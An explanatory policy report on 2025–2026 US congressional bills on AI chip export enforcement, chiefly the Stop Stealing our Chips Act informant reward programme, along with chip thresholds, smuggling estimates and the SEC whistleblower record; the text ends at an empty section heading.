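# Congressional bills on AI chip export enforcement, 2025–2026: informant rewards, priority for US buyers and limits on sales to China

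## How the United States controls AI chip exports and how chips slip through

Export controls are government limits on what companies may sell abroad, usually for security reasons. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to keep the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips out of China. These chips are mostly graphics processing units. The American companies Nvidia and AMD design them, and TSMC manufactures most of them in Taiwan. AI developers link thousands of them together to train a model and then run it for users.

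Until 2025, the executive branch made nearly all of these rules by itself. In 2025 and 2026, members of Congress introduced several bills. One would pay informants who report smuggling, another would give American buyers priority in buying chips, and others would write limits on sales to China into law. The Chip Security Act would require the US government to track chips after they leave the country.

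### Licences

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and Congress has delegated much of that power to the executive branch. Since 1949 it has passed four general statutes on exports of "dual-use" goods, which are civilian goods with military uses (Khawam, 2026, *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*). The current one is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). Under it, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the list of controlled goods, decides on licences and pursues violators.

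An export licence is permission from BIS for a particular export that the rules otherwise forbid. Whether a seller needs one depends on the goods, the destination and the buyer, and BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign companies that need closer scrutiny wherever they are. After the first delivery, moving a controlled chip from one foreign country to another (a re-export) or handing it to a new user in the same country (an in-country transfer) can also require a licence. The rules also cover foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, even if they never enter the United States.

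BIS reviews each license application under a standard set by regulation. Under a "presumption of denial", the applicant should expect a refusal; under "case-by-case review", BIS weighs the facts of the sale. The choice of standard can matter as much as the list of controlled goods, and BIS can change the standard by publishing a new rule, without a vote in Congress. It did so in January 2026 for Nvidia's H200, a chip far above the old limits. Several of the bills would codify limits, writing executive rules into statute so that the executive branch could not loosen them alone.

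### Which chips the rules cover

BIS mostly controls chips by what they can do, not by name. Its main yardstick is total processing performance (TPP), which the export rules define as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, and the 2 in the formula counts the multiplication and the addition separately. The bit length is the size of those numbers in bits. Multiplying by it makes chips comparable whether their makers quote speeds for 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic.

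Analysts use Nvidia's H100 chip as a standard unit. It can perform about 990 trillion multiply-accumulate operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 990 × 8, or roughly 15,800. On 16-bit numbers it runs at half the speed, but the bit length doubles, so the TPP is the same. *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), from the research firm Rhodium Group, equates 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 H100s, which also comes to about 15,800 each.

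The second yardstick relates that power to the chip's size:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

The die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits, and the "applicable" die area includes only silicon made with advanced transistors. The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19. Under the strictest category of the rules in early 2025, a chip needed a licence for export to China if its TPP reached 4,800, or if its TPP reached 1,600 and its density reached 5.92. The H100 exceeds each of these limits several times over. Without the density test, a designer could split one large processor into several small ones, each below the TPP limit, for the customer to combine in a server.

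After the first controls of October 2022, Nvidia sold China two chips, the A800 and H800, designed to stay just within them. Gregory Allen, a policy analyst who testified to Congress in 2025, said that former officials had recognised the problem by December 2022 but that the government took until October 2023 to change the thresholds. Nvidia's disclosed sales to China over roughly that year exceeded 9 billion dollars, though precise figures for the two chips are not public. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fall below the new thresholds. Neither formula counts memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip exchanges data with its memory, and a chip with modest TPP and fast memory can still be very useful for running models.

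In early 2025, BIS applied a presumption of denial to licences for selling China chips like the H100 or H200, but Nvidia could ship the H20 without a licence. China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, equal in computing power to about 220,000 H100s, by the time Commerce imposed a licence requirement on them in April 2025, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling by the research institute Epoch AI. The administration reversed that decision in July.

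The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 also limited a large middle group of countries, including Switzerland and Saudi Arabia, to 790 million TPP of advanced chips each between 2025 and 2027. H20 chips did not count toward the limit. The framework was partly meant to keep chips from reaching China through third countries. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply with its main provisions, Commerce announced that it would rescind the framework.

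### Diversion

Controlled chips rarely go straight from an American seller to a Chinese buyer. Usually a company in a country where the sale is lawful, often in Southeast Asia, orders servers that contain the chips, names itself as the user and passes them on through brokers. This is called diversion, which means that a controlled chip reaches a forbidden buyer or place after an apparently lawful sale. Some of the middlemen are shell companies, while others may run real data centres but hold fewer chips than they imported, which is harder to notice from outside. Selling the chips is less risky once they are in China, because Chinese law does not forbid their resale, and dealers there can charge perhaps one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price.

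Nobody has a count of the chips that leave this way. The best recent estimate, from Epoch AI in April 2026, is a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100. The median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips from both the supply end and the buyers' end. The two estimates should roughly agree, because a smuggled chip has to leave a lawful supply chain and then find a buyer. For the supply estimate, the researchers collected indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025 and added up the chips that had allegedly gone missing, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two alleged schemes account for nearly nine tenths of that total. The researchers lowered it to allow for allegations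 that may be wrong and chips that may never have arrived, and raised it to allow for undetected schemes. The upward adjustment rests largely on judgement. They assumed that about 25 percent of diversion is detected, with a range of 10 to 80 percent (a footnote puts the upper end at 60), drawing partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

The estimate from the buyers' end is the number of dealers in China (38 to 150 for 2024) times the number of chips a dealer sells in a year (about 200 to 12,000), plus an allowance for chips that bypass the dealers. Running both calculations many times, with inputs drawn at random from their ranges, gave a median of 530,000 for the supply end and 700,000 for the buyers' end.

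Two earlier estimates exist. One comes from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank: CNAS (2025) put the number for 2024 at anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, with a median of about 140,000. The other is by an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, who projected the CNAS figure forward through 2025. Epoch AI set the three side by side, with 90 percent ranges in brackets:

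| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | not estimated separately | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | not estimated | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| H100-equivalents, both years | not estimated | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The estimates are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS number, and Epoch AI took its method for the buyers' end, including the range of sales per dealer, largely from CNAS. Epoch AI's combined range is also narrower than the range from either end alone, because averaging two estimates cancels some of their errors. This works only to the extent that the errors are independent, and Epoch AI thinks it likely that some of the same chips turn up at both ends. The true uncertainty is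 therefore probably wider than the published range. Still, even the lower bound is enough chips to matter to China's AI industry, and the case for better enforcement does not depend on the exact median.

None of these numbers include one large channel. A Chinese company can rent time on chips in a data centre abroad without any chip entering China. American rules generally allowed this when Epoch AI published its study, though Commerce took a first step against it in November 2026.

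### The enforcers

BIS has few people to police this trade. *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), the bureau head's July 2026 testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, put the enforcement unit at 299 positions and $122 million for fiscal year 2026. Only 25 of its officials worked overseas, where diversion happens. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 280,000 chips were smuggled in 2025, or about 11,000 for each official abroad, and these officials also cover every other controlled product.

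Kessler told the committee that his staff had more cases and leads than they could handle. He was asking for money at the time, so his claim calls for some caution, but the request gives an idea of how large the administration thinks the gap is. It sought 301 million dollars, 669 positions and 65 overseas officials for this work in fiscal year 2027. *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026) notes that the administration sought 450 million dollars for the whole bureau, compared with 235 million enacted for 2026. Congress sets the budget and does not have to grant the request. It is also unclear how well BIS knows its own needs. The GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the bureau's funding had roughly doubled between fiscal years 2013 and 2024 while it had no long-term workforce plan.

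According to Kessler, fines rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, much faster than staffing. The increase is weak evidence about AI chip enforcement, because the three settlements he singled out concerned chipmaking equipment, chip design software, and microelectronics and automotive software. The large chip case he mentioned was a criminal indictment over servers sent through Southeast Asia.

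### The tracking mandate

The later bills are easiest to judge against the Chip Security Act, the main proposal for a tracking mandate, meaning a legal duty to equip exported chips with a way of checking their location or accounting for them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. Its sponsor, Huizenga (2026), then offered a version for the House defence bill. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* would give the Commerce Secretary one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips sent abroad. The mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether a chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern, but it need not be a tracker. It could consist of location checks in which the chip exchanges signals with a trusted server, periodic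 audits at the buyer's site, or regular attestations by an American-headquartered company that it controls its chips and can account for them all. The Secretary could keep a register of each chip's whereabouts and current user. The bill would not direct the Secretary to require a kill switch or hardware changes for location checks, and it allows a waiver where, among other conditions, the mandate unduly burdens American competitiveness. The Senate version that the U.S. Congress took up in 2025 was stricter, requiring location verification and giving the Secretary 180 days to act. The text that leaders accepted in December 2026 appears closer to the House approach. Eastland's Bloomberg report, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, describes a choice between location tracking and inventory monitoring.

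### How the defence bill carries other bills

A bill can win a committee vote like that one and still fail because it never gets time on the floor. Sponsors therefore try to attach their proposals to a bill that has to pass, usually the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill, which Congress has passed every year for about half a century.

The House and Senate Armed Services Committees each write their own version of the defense policy bill. On 4 June 2026, the House committee spent 14 hours on its text, considered about 70 member amendments and several bundles of amendments, and approved the bill 44 to 12, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. Members outside the committees can propose amendments when the bill goes to the floor. In the House, they submit them to the Rules Committee, which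 decides which ones the chamber will consider. Huizenga's tracking text went through this process. The full House passed its version on 22 July by 219 to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

Much of the Senate's work on the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) goes into a manager's amendment, a package of changes that the senators steering the bill negotiate beforehand and offer together. Provisions in the package do not need separate votes. The 2026 package was to include the Chip Security Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act on sales to China and the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from the Office of Senator Banks. But the package can advance only if the bill does, and on 14 July the Senate voted 50 to 46 to start debate, short of the 60 votes needed. According to *Chairman Wicker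 Issues Statement on the NDAA* (2026), from the Office of Senator Wicker, the stalled bill would have taken in 86 further amendments, including chip provisions.

Negotiators from the two chambers then settle on a single text. Leaders of other committees can hold up provisions in their own field. In the Senate, export controls fall under the Banking Committee, whose chairman, Tim Scott, gave the last approval for the three chip measures on 3 December 2026. The White House and companies also press for late changes at this stage, largely out of public view. A year earlier, the GAIN AI Act, the bill on priority for American buyers, was dropped at this stage even though the Senate had passed it. Each chamber then votes on the agreed text as a whole, so a member can oppose the chip provisions only by voting against the entire defence bill. The President then signs or vetoes the bill.

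## The bill to pay informants for reporting export violations (April 2025 to May 2026)

Senators Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the Stop Stealing our Chips Act (S. 1473) on 10 April 2025. The bill would pay people who report violations of existing export rules to the Commerce Department, using money from the resulting fines. It would not change what companies may sell to China.

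The case for paying informants is that a diversion usually looks lawful on paper, and the people who know otherwise tend to work in the trade. In *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls* (2025), Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lists the likely informants as employees of American exporters, server makers and distributors, and of resellers and data centres in the countries that chips pass through. Grunewald also reports that BIS hesitates to fine a company without evidence that it knew of the violation, which an employee who saw the company's emails can supply.

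This section draws on the full text of two versions of the Senate bill. The legislation-tracking site Bill Sponsor reproduces the introduced version as *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025), and the U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* is the version the Senate passed on 20 May 2026. The rules described below are the same in both unless noted. Both versions would add a new section, 1761A, to the Export Control Reform Act. Despite the bill's title, the section would apply to any violation of the export control rules under that Act, so someone who reported an illegal shipment of machine tools to Russia could also claim an award.

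### Who may report, and what counts

The bill defines a "whistleblower" as any individual who gives the Secretary of Commerce information about a possible violation, alone or jointly with others. The definition expressly includes people who are not US citizens. Without that clause, the bill would not cover most of the people who handle diverted chips, since the resellers and warehouses are mainly abroad.

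Only individuals qualify for an award. According to Grunewald, the largest known violation involving AI chips came to light after the research firm TechInsights found that a Huawei chip appeared to come from TSMC's factories and told TSMC, which reported the matter to the US authorities. TechInsights could not have collected an award under the bill, but one of its analysts might have by reporting the finding to Commerce as an individual.

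Federal employees acting within the scope of their duties cannot be informants. The introduced text also excluded anyone on the Treasury Department's main sanctions list. The Senate extended the exclusion to people on two Commerce lists, the Entity List and the Denied Persons List, which names those BIS has barred from export transactions. An engineer at a Chinese company on the Entity List could still report violations unless personally listed.

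An informant earns an award only for "original information", which has to meet four conditions:

1. It comes from the informant's own knowledge or analysis.
2. The Secretary does not have it from any other source.
3. It does not come exclusively from news reports, court or administrative hearings, or government reports, audits or investigations, unless the informant was the source of the allegation there.
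4. The informant offers it voluntarily, before any official asks.

These conditions favour whoever comes forward first. A sales manager who waits until an investigator calls gets nothing for answering questions. An employee who reports a scheme BIS already knows about gets nothing unless the report adds something new, and cannot find out beforehand whether BIS knows. The word "analysis" leaves room for outsiders who work out from customs records or corporate filings that a buyer cannot be what it claims.

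### From report to investigation

Commerce would have 120 days after enactment to open a secure online portal for reports. The Senate's version would let it adapt an existing portal, and would let people report goods that "have been, are being, or are about to be" shipped unlawfully, as well as violators. That addition is useful for chips because an early report might let officials stop a container before it leaves Malaysia, instead of only helping them punish someone later.

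An informant may also report anonymously outside the portal, for example through a lawyer. The Secretary can still demand a name before paying an award, so an informant who stays fully anonymous may not be able to collect one.

Within 60 days of receiving a report, the Secretary must decide whether it is credible and, if it is, open a formal investigation. This is a demanding requirement for an agency whose head says it already has more leads than it can handle. Officials could not formally set aside a credible report about a small shipment to concentrate on a large one. They may bar people who repeatedly send reports that are not credible, but a bar is hard to apply to anonymous informants.

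The introduced bill also gave Commerce 180 days to finish each investigation, unless the Secretary found it "particularly complex". The Senate replaced this limit with a requirement that the Secretary proceed with urgency and finish within a reasonable time. Grunewald had argued that long delays have weakened other reward programmes, because few people will risk a career for a payment that might arrive a decade later. Removing the limit therefore hurts informants, but probably less than it appears to, because a diversion through shell companies in three countries would nearly always count as complex, and the introduced bill set no penalty for missing the deadline.

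### From fine to award

The size of an award depends on what the government actually receives:

A = r × C, where 0.10 ≤ r ≤ 0.30

Here A is the total award, C is the part of the fine that the government has collected, and r is a rate that the Secretary chooses based on the accuracy, relevance, timeliness and usefulness of the information. The limits of 10 and 30 percent apply to the total award. People who submit a report together split the award equally.

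A recent settlement shows the scale. Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking machines, agreed to pay $252 million over the alleged illegal transshipment of its equipment, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*. Nothing suggests that an informant played a part, and a fine that Commerce collected before the bill became law would not pay into its fund. But suppose that the same case had begun with an employee's report under the new law, and that the company had paid in full:

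- The smallest lawful award would be 0.10 × $252 million = $25.2 million.
- The largest would be 0.30 × $252 million = $75.6 million.
- At a middle rate of 20 percent the award would be $50.4 million. Two colleagues who had reported jointly would receive $25.2 million each, and $201.6 million would be left for the programme's other uses and the Treasury.

If the company had paid only $100 million of the fine, the range would fall to between $10 million and $30 million.

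Most cases are much smaller. Grunewald calculates that civil and criminal export penalties since 1996 have totaled $13 million in the median year, adjusted for inflation. If informants had prompted every case, awards in a median year would have totaled $1.3 million to $3.9 million. He also estimates that an insider at TSMC could have earned more than $150 million by reporting the Huawei chips when half of them had been made. That figure seems to apply the highest award rate to half of the billion-dollar penalty that Reuters reported as possible. At the lowest rate, the award would be about $50 million.

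### Where an informant could end up with nothing

Even after a large fine, an informant might not be paid, because under both versions of the bill the Secretary "may pay" an award but does not have to. The 10 percent minimum applies only if the Secretary decides to make an award, and the bill contains no procedure for appealing a refusal. A Secretary who believed in the programme would have a strong reason to pay, since word of an unpaid informant would discourage others from reporting.

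Tying awards to the money collected causes more trouble in chip cases. Suppose a broker in Southeast Asia passes $100 million worth of servers to a buyer in China. BIS can impose a civil fine of up to twice the value of the transaction, or $200 million, and the award would be $20 million to $60 million if Commerce collected the full amount. If the broker is a shell company with $400,000 in the bank and Commerce collects all of it, the award is $40,000 to $120,000. Often Commerce would collect nothing, because it has no easy way to enforce a fine against a company without assets in the United States. Grunewald calls this the bill's most notable drawback, but replies that many violators, including TSMC, are large or have substantial business in America.

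That reply is sound for manufacturers and server companies, but much weaker for the brokers who carry out most of the last steps of a diversion. The bill's text offers a partial way around this problem, because the award depends on a fine against any violator, even one the report did not name. A warehouse worker who exposes a shell company could collect if the evidence led BIS to fine the American distributor that supplied it. BIS would still have to show what the distributor knew.

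Linking awards to money collected discourages fraud. Grunewald points out that people who staged a violation to earn a reward would lose money, because they would pay a $10 million fine and get back only $1 million to $3 million. This reasoning works only if someone pays the fine. If Commerce paid awards on fines it had imposed but not collected, a smuggler could set up an empty company, have a friend report it and share the award. A modest flat payment for reports that led to a seizure would reward honest informants with less risk of fraud, but neither version of the bill includes one.

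The passed bill has another gap on seizures. The Senate added forfeiture, the government's permanent taking of property involved in a violation, to the results that the programme should reward. But the clauses on eligibility and award size still refer only to fines, and only fines go into the fund that pays awards. If a report led officials to seize $50 million worth of chips and the smuggler then vanished without paying a fine, the informant would apparently receive nothing.

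It is also unclear whether criminal fines would go into the fund. In March 2026 the Justice Department unsealed an indictment over more than $2.5 billion worth of AI servers, the kind of scheme the bill's sponsors most want informants to report. But the fund would receive fines that the Secretary of Commerce collects in cases the Secretary brings, and the Justice Department brings the criminal cases. The Senate also barred from the fund any money due to the Crime Victims Fund, where most federal criminal fines go. Another clause, already in the introduced bill, would exempt money due to the new fund from going to the Crime Victims Fund. The two clauses seem to conflict, and Commerce or a court would have to decide which prevails. An informant might still be eligible for an award on a criminal fine, but Commerce might have to pay it with money from other cases.

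### Who could not collect

The bill bars awards to some of the people best placed to notice a violation, including officers and directors who learned of it through a company's internal process for handling legal violations, employees of firms that do the company's compliance work or internal audits, and certain outside accountants. Without this rule, a compliance officer might report a problem to the government for the award instead of fixing it. The bill also bars awards for information obtained by committing a crime.

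A person otherwise barred from a reward can still collect one if reporting seemed necessary to prevent conduct likely to cause "significant financial harm", if the company seemed to be obstructing an investigation, or if at least 120 days have passed since the person raised the matter internally. The first exception suits securities fraud, where investors lose money, but fits chip smuggling badly, because smuggling usually makes money for everyone involved and the harm is to national security. The Senate had a year to adapt the wording but did not change it.

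The exceptions also lift the entire bar, including the part about information obtained through a crime. Read literally, the text would let an employee who broke into a colleague's computer collect a reward after reporting the matter to a supervisor and waiting 120 days. This is presumably a drafting error. The text doesn't explicitly exclude people who took part in the smuggling, but Commerce could argue that someone who learned of a conspiracy by joining it obtained the information through a crime. Accomplices often know the most, so how the Secretary reads that clause could determine how useful the programme is.

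### Protection from retaliation

An employer may not dismiss, demote, threaten or harass an informant for lawfully reporting a violation or helping with an investigation. Informants who suffer retaliation can sue in federal district court and, if they win, get their job back, twice their lost pay with interest, and legal costs. The time limit for suing is six years from the retaliation, or three years from when the employee learned or should have learned the relevant facts, with a maximum of ten years. Someone who knowingly makes a false report is not protected.

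The definition of an informant also leaves a gap in the protection against retaliation. The retaliation clause covers reports to an employer, but an informant is defined as someone who has given information to the Secretary. An employee who tells only a supervisor and is then fired may therefore have no claim. This affects compliance staff most, since the 120-day exception encourages them to report to their own company first. The text does not make clear whether they must wait 120 days before contacting Commerce or only before being paid. If only payment has to wait, they could protect themselves by reporting to both on the same day.

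Workers abroad would get less from these provisions. Neither version explicitly extends the ban on retaliation to foreign employers, and subpoenas for witnesses reach only people inside the United States. For a reseller's employee in Kuala Lumpur, secrecy would probably be the better protection. Commerce could not disclose anything likely to identify an informant, and the information would be exempt from public records requests. But a defendant may be entitled to the information in a public proceeding, prosecutors may show it to a grand jury or to witnesses, and the Secretary may share it with other agencies, including foreign police, on whatever assurances of confidentiality the Secretary thinks appropriate. Such sharing could put an informant at risk in a country whose officials are friendly with the smugglers.

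### The fund

Fines from cases that depend on an informant's report would go into a new Treasury account, the Export Compliance Accountability Fund. Commerce could spend the money on awards and on running the programme, including reviewing and investigating reports, without further approval from Congress. Once it had paid all outstanding awards, it could use the fund for export enforcement in general. Any money left at the end of each fiscal year would return to the Treasury.

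Rounds presents the programme as needing no new appropriation, and Grunewald thinks it would probably pay for itself. Grunewald acknowledges that the programme needs fines to operate and must operate to produce fines, but he argues that BIS already collects enough in penalties each year for the programme to establish itself within a year or two. However, the bill would give the fund only fines that result from informants' reports, and those would take time to arrive. Until then, BIS would have to cover the programme's costs, including publicity, from its ordinary budget. The programme would therefore compete with existing enforcement for money and staff, possibly for several years, unless Congress raised the bureau's budget.

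### What the Senate changed

The Senate replaced the whole text of the bill with a substitute from Rounds, which the Congressional Record (2026) prints in full as amendment 5445. The award percentages, the 60-day review, the conditions for original information and the remedies for retaliation stayed as they were. The main changes were these:

| | Introduced, April 2025 | Passed by the Senate, May 2026 |
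|---|---|---|
| Lists that exclude a person | Treasury sanctions list | Also the Entity List and Denied Persons List |
| Results the programme rewards | Fines | Fines or forfeiture, though the award clauses still mention only fines |
| Subject of reports | Violators | Violators, and goods shipped or about to be shipped unlawfully |
| Time to finish an investigation | 180 days, unless particularly complex | A reasonable time |
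| Updates to the informant | Every 30 days | Every 90 days |
| Oath | None | No award unless the report is under penalty of perjury |
| Money left at year's end | All to the Treasury | Commerce keeps the estimated amount of outstanding awards |
| Fines that go to victims' funds | No exception | Stay out of the new fund |

Several of these changes reduce Commerce's workload. Officials could write to informants less often and decline to confirm that an investigation exists, so an informant might hear very little for years. In *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, its announcement of the bill's passage, Senator Mike Rounds' office still promises updates every 30 days, which was the rule in the introduced bill.

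Other changes fix faults in the introduced bill. Under that text, if Commerce had collected a fine in September and decided on the award the following spring, the Treasury would have taken the money in between. The perjury rule addresses Grunewald's concern that employees might exaggerate in the hope of a large payment. He noted that the Securities and Exchange Commission, whose reward programme was the model for this bill, requires informants to swear that their information is true. The introduced bill had no such rule.

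### Supporters and objections

Rounds argues that smuggling continues despite the controls, and his office cites reporting that at least eight Chinese networks have each made deals worth more than $100 million. *Kean, Johnson Introduce Bill to Protect American AI Chips* (2025), from the Office of Representative Tom Kean, Jr., adds that BIS often lacks the timely and credible information it needs to open an investigation. The House bill's cosponsors include John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, its senior Democrat. FDD Action, a Washington advocacy group, urged members to vote for the bill in *Action Alert* (2026). After the Senate vote, the director of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that lobbies on AI policy, called on the House to act quickly, according to Rocco's *Senate Passes Bipartisan Stop Stealing our Chips Act*.

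Public opposition to the informant bill is hard to find. When the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a large set of export control bills in April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *AI Export Control Measures Aimed at China Gain Steam in US House* (2026) predicted objections from the White House and industry, but it mentioned only concerns about limits on chipmaking tools. One committee member voted against the informant bill, and the official summary does not name the member or give a reason. Companies have little to gain from publicly opposing rewards for reporting crime, so their silence does not show that they support the bill.

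The more substantial criticisms come from people who support the idea. Grunewald acknowledges that employees might take a problem to the government when the company could have fixed it. The 120-day exception addresses this only for compliance staff, and an ordinary salesman has no financial reason under the bill to tell his employer first. Grunewald also suggests a law that would let private citizens sue violators and keep part of the penalty, as the False Claims Act does for fraud against the government. That would help when officials decline to pursue a case, whereas an informant under this bill depends on Commerce being willing to impose a fine. This approach is legally risky because a federal judge in Florida ruled such suits unconstitutional in 2024, and the case was on appeal when Grunewald wrote.

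### Where the bill stands

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved H.R. 6322 by 43 votes to 1 on 22 April 2026, after adopting an amendment by voice vote, according to its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). On the same day it unanimously approved bills that would double the maximum civil fine to four times the value of the transaction and extend the time limit for export cases from five years to ten. The higher fine would raise the largest possible reward, and the longer time limit would give slow investigations a better chance of ending in a fine and therefore a reward, though neither change would help if the violator had no assets.

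The House version may also limit rewards to information that leads to enforcement actions of more than $1 million, which would affect many informants. FDD Action described it that way the day before the committee vote. The Senate's text has no minimum. In a median year, with $13 million in total penalties, at most a dozen actions could exceed $1 million.

The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent four weeks later. Senator John Barrasso asked to take it from the Banking Committee, which had not reported it, adopt the Rounds substitute and pass the amended bill. Any senator could have stopped this by objecting, but none did. Because there were no recorded votes, the bill's passage suggests that no senator strongly opposed it but doesn't show how many actively supported it.

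The House received S. 1473 on 21 May 2026 and held it at the desk instead of referring it to a committee, so House leaders could bring it directly to the floor. The bill would go to the President if the House passed the Senate's text unchanged, but the Senate would have to agree to any House changes. Reports through early December 2026 mention no House vote.

The annual defence bill appears not to include the informant bill. In November, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) did not name it among the chip measures in the Senate's version, and The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs* did not name it among those cleared in December. Congressional leaders had not yet released the full text, so a late addition remained possible, but no report pointed to one. Bills that have not passed both chambers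 lapse when the new Congress takes office on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce the informant bill unless the House passes it before then.

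## What paid-informant programmes have achieved elsewhere

The informant bill copies the reward programme that Congress created for the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The award rates are the same, but the SEC pays only when penalties exceed $1 million. Researchers have also studied private lawsuits under the False Claims Act, the 1863 law on fraud against the government. Neither programme deals with export violations, so both are indirect evidence about what the bill would do.

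### The SEC's record

In the fiscal year ending 30 September 2026, the SEC received about 26,000 tips and awarded more than $158 million to 65 people, according to National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* (2026). The table also covers the three previous years, with civil penalties from Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026).

| Fiscal year | Tips | Awards to informants | All enforcement actions | Civil penalties |
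|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,000 | about $600 million | 784 | $1.6 billion |
| 2024 | 24,000 | $255 million | 583 | $2.1 billion |
| 2025 | 27,000 | about $60 million | 456 | $7.2 billion |
| 2026 | 26,000 | about $158 million | 348 | $343 million |

The last two columns cover all SEC cases, including those that began without an informant, so they do not measure what the tips produced. The 2025 penalty figure is also misleadingly high. The SEC's headline total for that year, including repaid profits, was $17.9 billion, but National Law Review puts it at about $2.7 billion after adjustments.

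Tips to the SEC rose by 44 percent between 2023 and 2026, while its enforcement actions fell by 56 percent. The SEC's leaders say they now prefer fewer and more serious cases, and the number might have fallen further without the tips. But more tips don't guarantee more cases, and the results of a programme at the Commerce Department would also depend on how keen its leaders were to punish exporters.

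The number of tips is also a poor measure of how many people come forward. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) attributes about 12,000 of that year's 27,000 tips to two people, who had sent more than 14,000 the year before. Tips from everyone else therefore rose from about 10,000 to about 15,000, a much faster increase than in the total. Lawyers for informants now say AI is causing a surge of tips, according to *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows* (Jarvis, 2026).

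Most applicants do not get an award. In fiscal year 2025 the SEC made awards to 48 people in 31 cases and turned down 275. It rejects people whose information its staff never used, for example, and people who came forward only after officials had asked them about the matter. Whistleblower Network News, which campaigns for informants, counted 24 refusals and no awards in the first three months of fiscal year 2026 (*SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*). The whole $158 million therefore came in the other nine months. In *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, written for a law firm that represents informants, Smoak (2026) thinks the SEC has become stingier but still strongly supports the programme.

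The SEC can absorb such swings because its award fund held $319 million at the end of fiscal year 2025, whereas the fund in the informant bill would start empty. The SEC paid informants $170 million that year, far more than it newly awarded, presumably because it was still paying awards from earlier years.

### Whether rewards deter fraud

Rewards may also prevent violations, since managers who fear being reported have a reason to obey the rules. This effect is hard to measure because the SEC programme covered all listed American companies at almost the same time, leaving no comparison group.

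*Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Berger and Lee, 2022) partly gets around this problem by comparing two groups of companies before and after the SEC programme began in 2011. By 2010, 17 states and the District of Columbia had their own versions of the False Claims Act that covered financial fraud. If a pension fund in one of these states owned a company's shares, an informant could already earn a reward for reporting accounting fraud there. The SEC programme therefore changed less for these companies than for those whose shares no such fund owned.

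They measured fraud with the F-score, which estimates from a company's accounts how likely it is to have manipulated them. The score fell by 12 to 22 percent at the newly exposed companies relative to the others. To show what this could mean, they combined the midpoint, 17 percent, with a separate estimate that 11.2 percent of large listed companies commit fraud:

0.17 × 11.2 percent = 1.9 percent of large listed companies

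On these figures, the programme would reduce the share of companies committing fraud from 11.2 to about 9.3 percent. The result assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed similar paths. A lower F-score also shows only that a company's accounts look less like those of past offenders, not that the company committed less fraud. But the comparison group also came under the SEC programme, so the study may understate the full effect. Berger and Lee did not estimate the programme's costs.

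The state laws seem to have had a similar effect. The F-score fell by 11.5 percent after companies became subject to one, and by more where the rewards were stronger. An earlier study by Lee covered 24 state pension funds in 16 states from 2001 to 2010 and found that the laws reduced the likelihood of fraud by 7 percent. Companies took two to three years on average to respond, according to *Do Corporate Whistleblower Laws Deter Accounting Fraud?* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. A similar delay would matter for chips because new generations arrive every year or two.

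In *Do the SEC Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd-Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting?*, Wiedman and Zhu also found that the SEC programme reduced aggressive financial reporting. The reduction was larger at companies with weaker internal reporting systems, which they assessed by rating how each company's code of ethics described its system and by checking whether the company had disclosed weaknesses in it. This is what one would expect if the outside reward deterred aggressive reporting that the company's own controls had not.

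### Whether larger rewards bring better information

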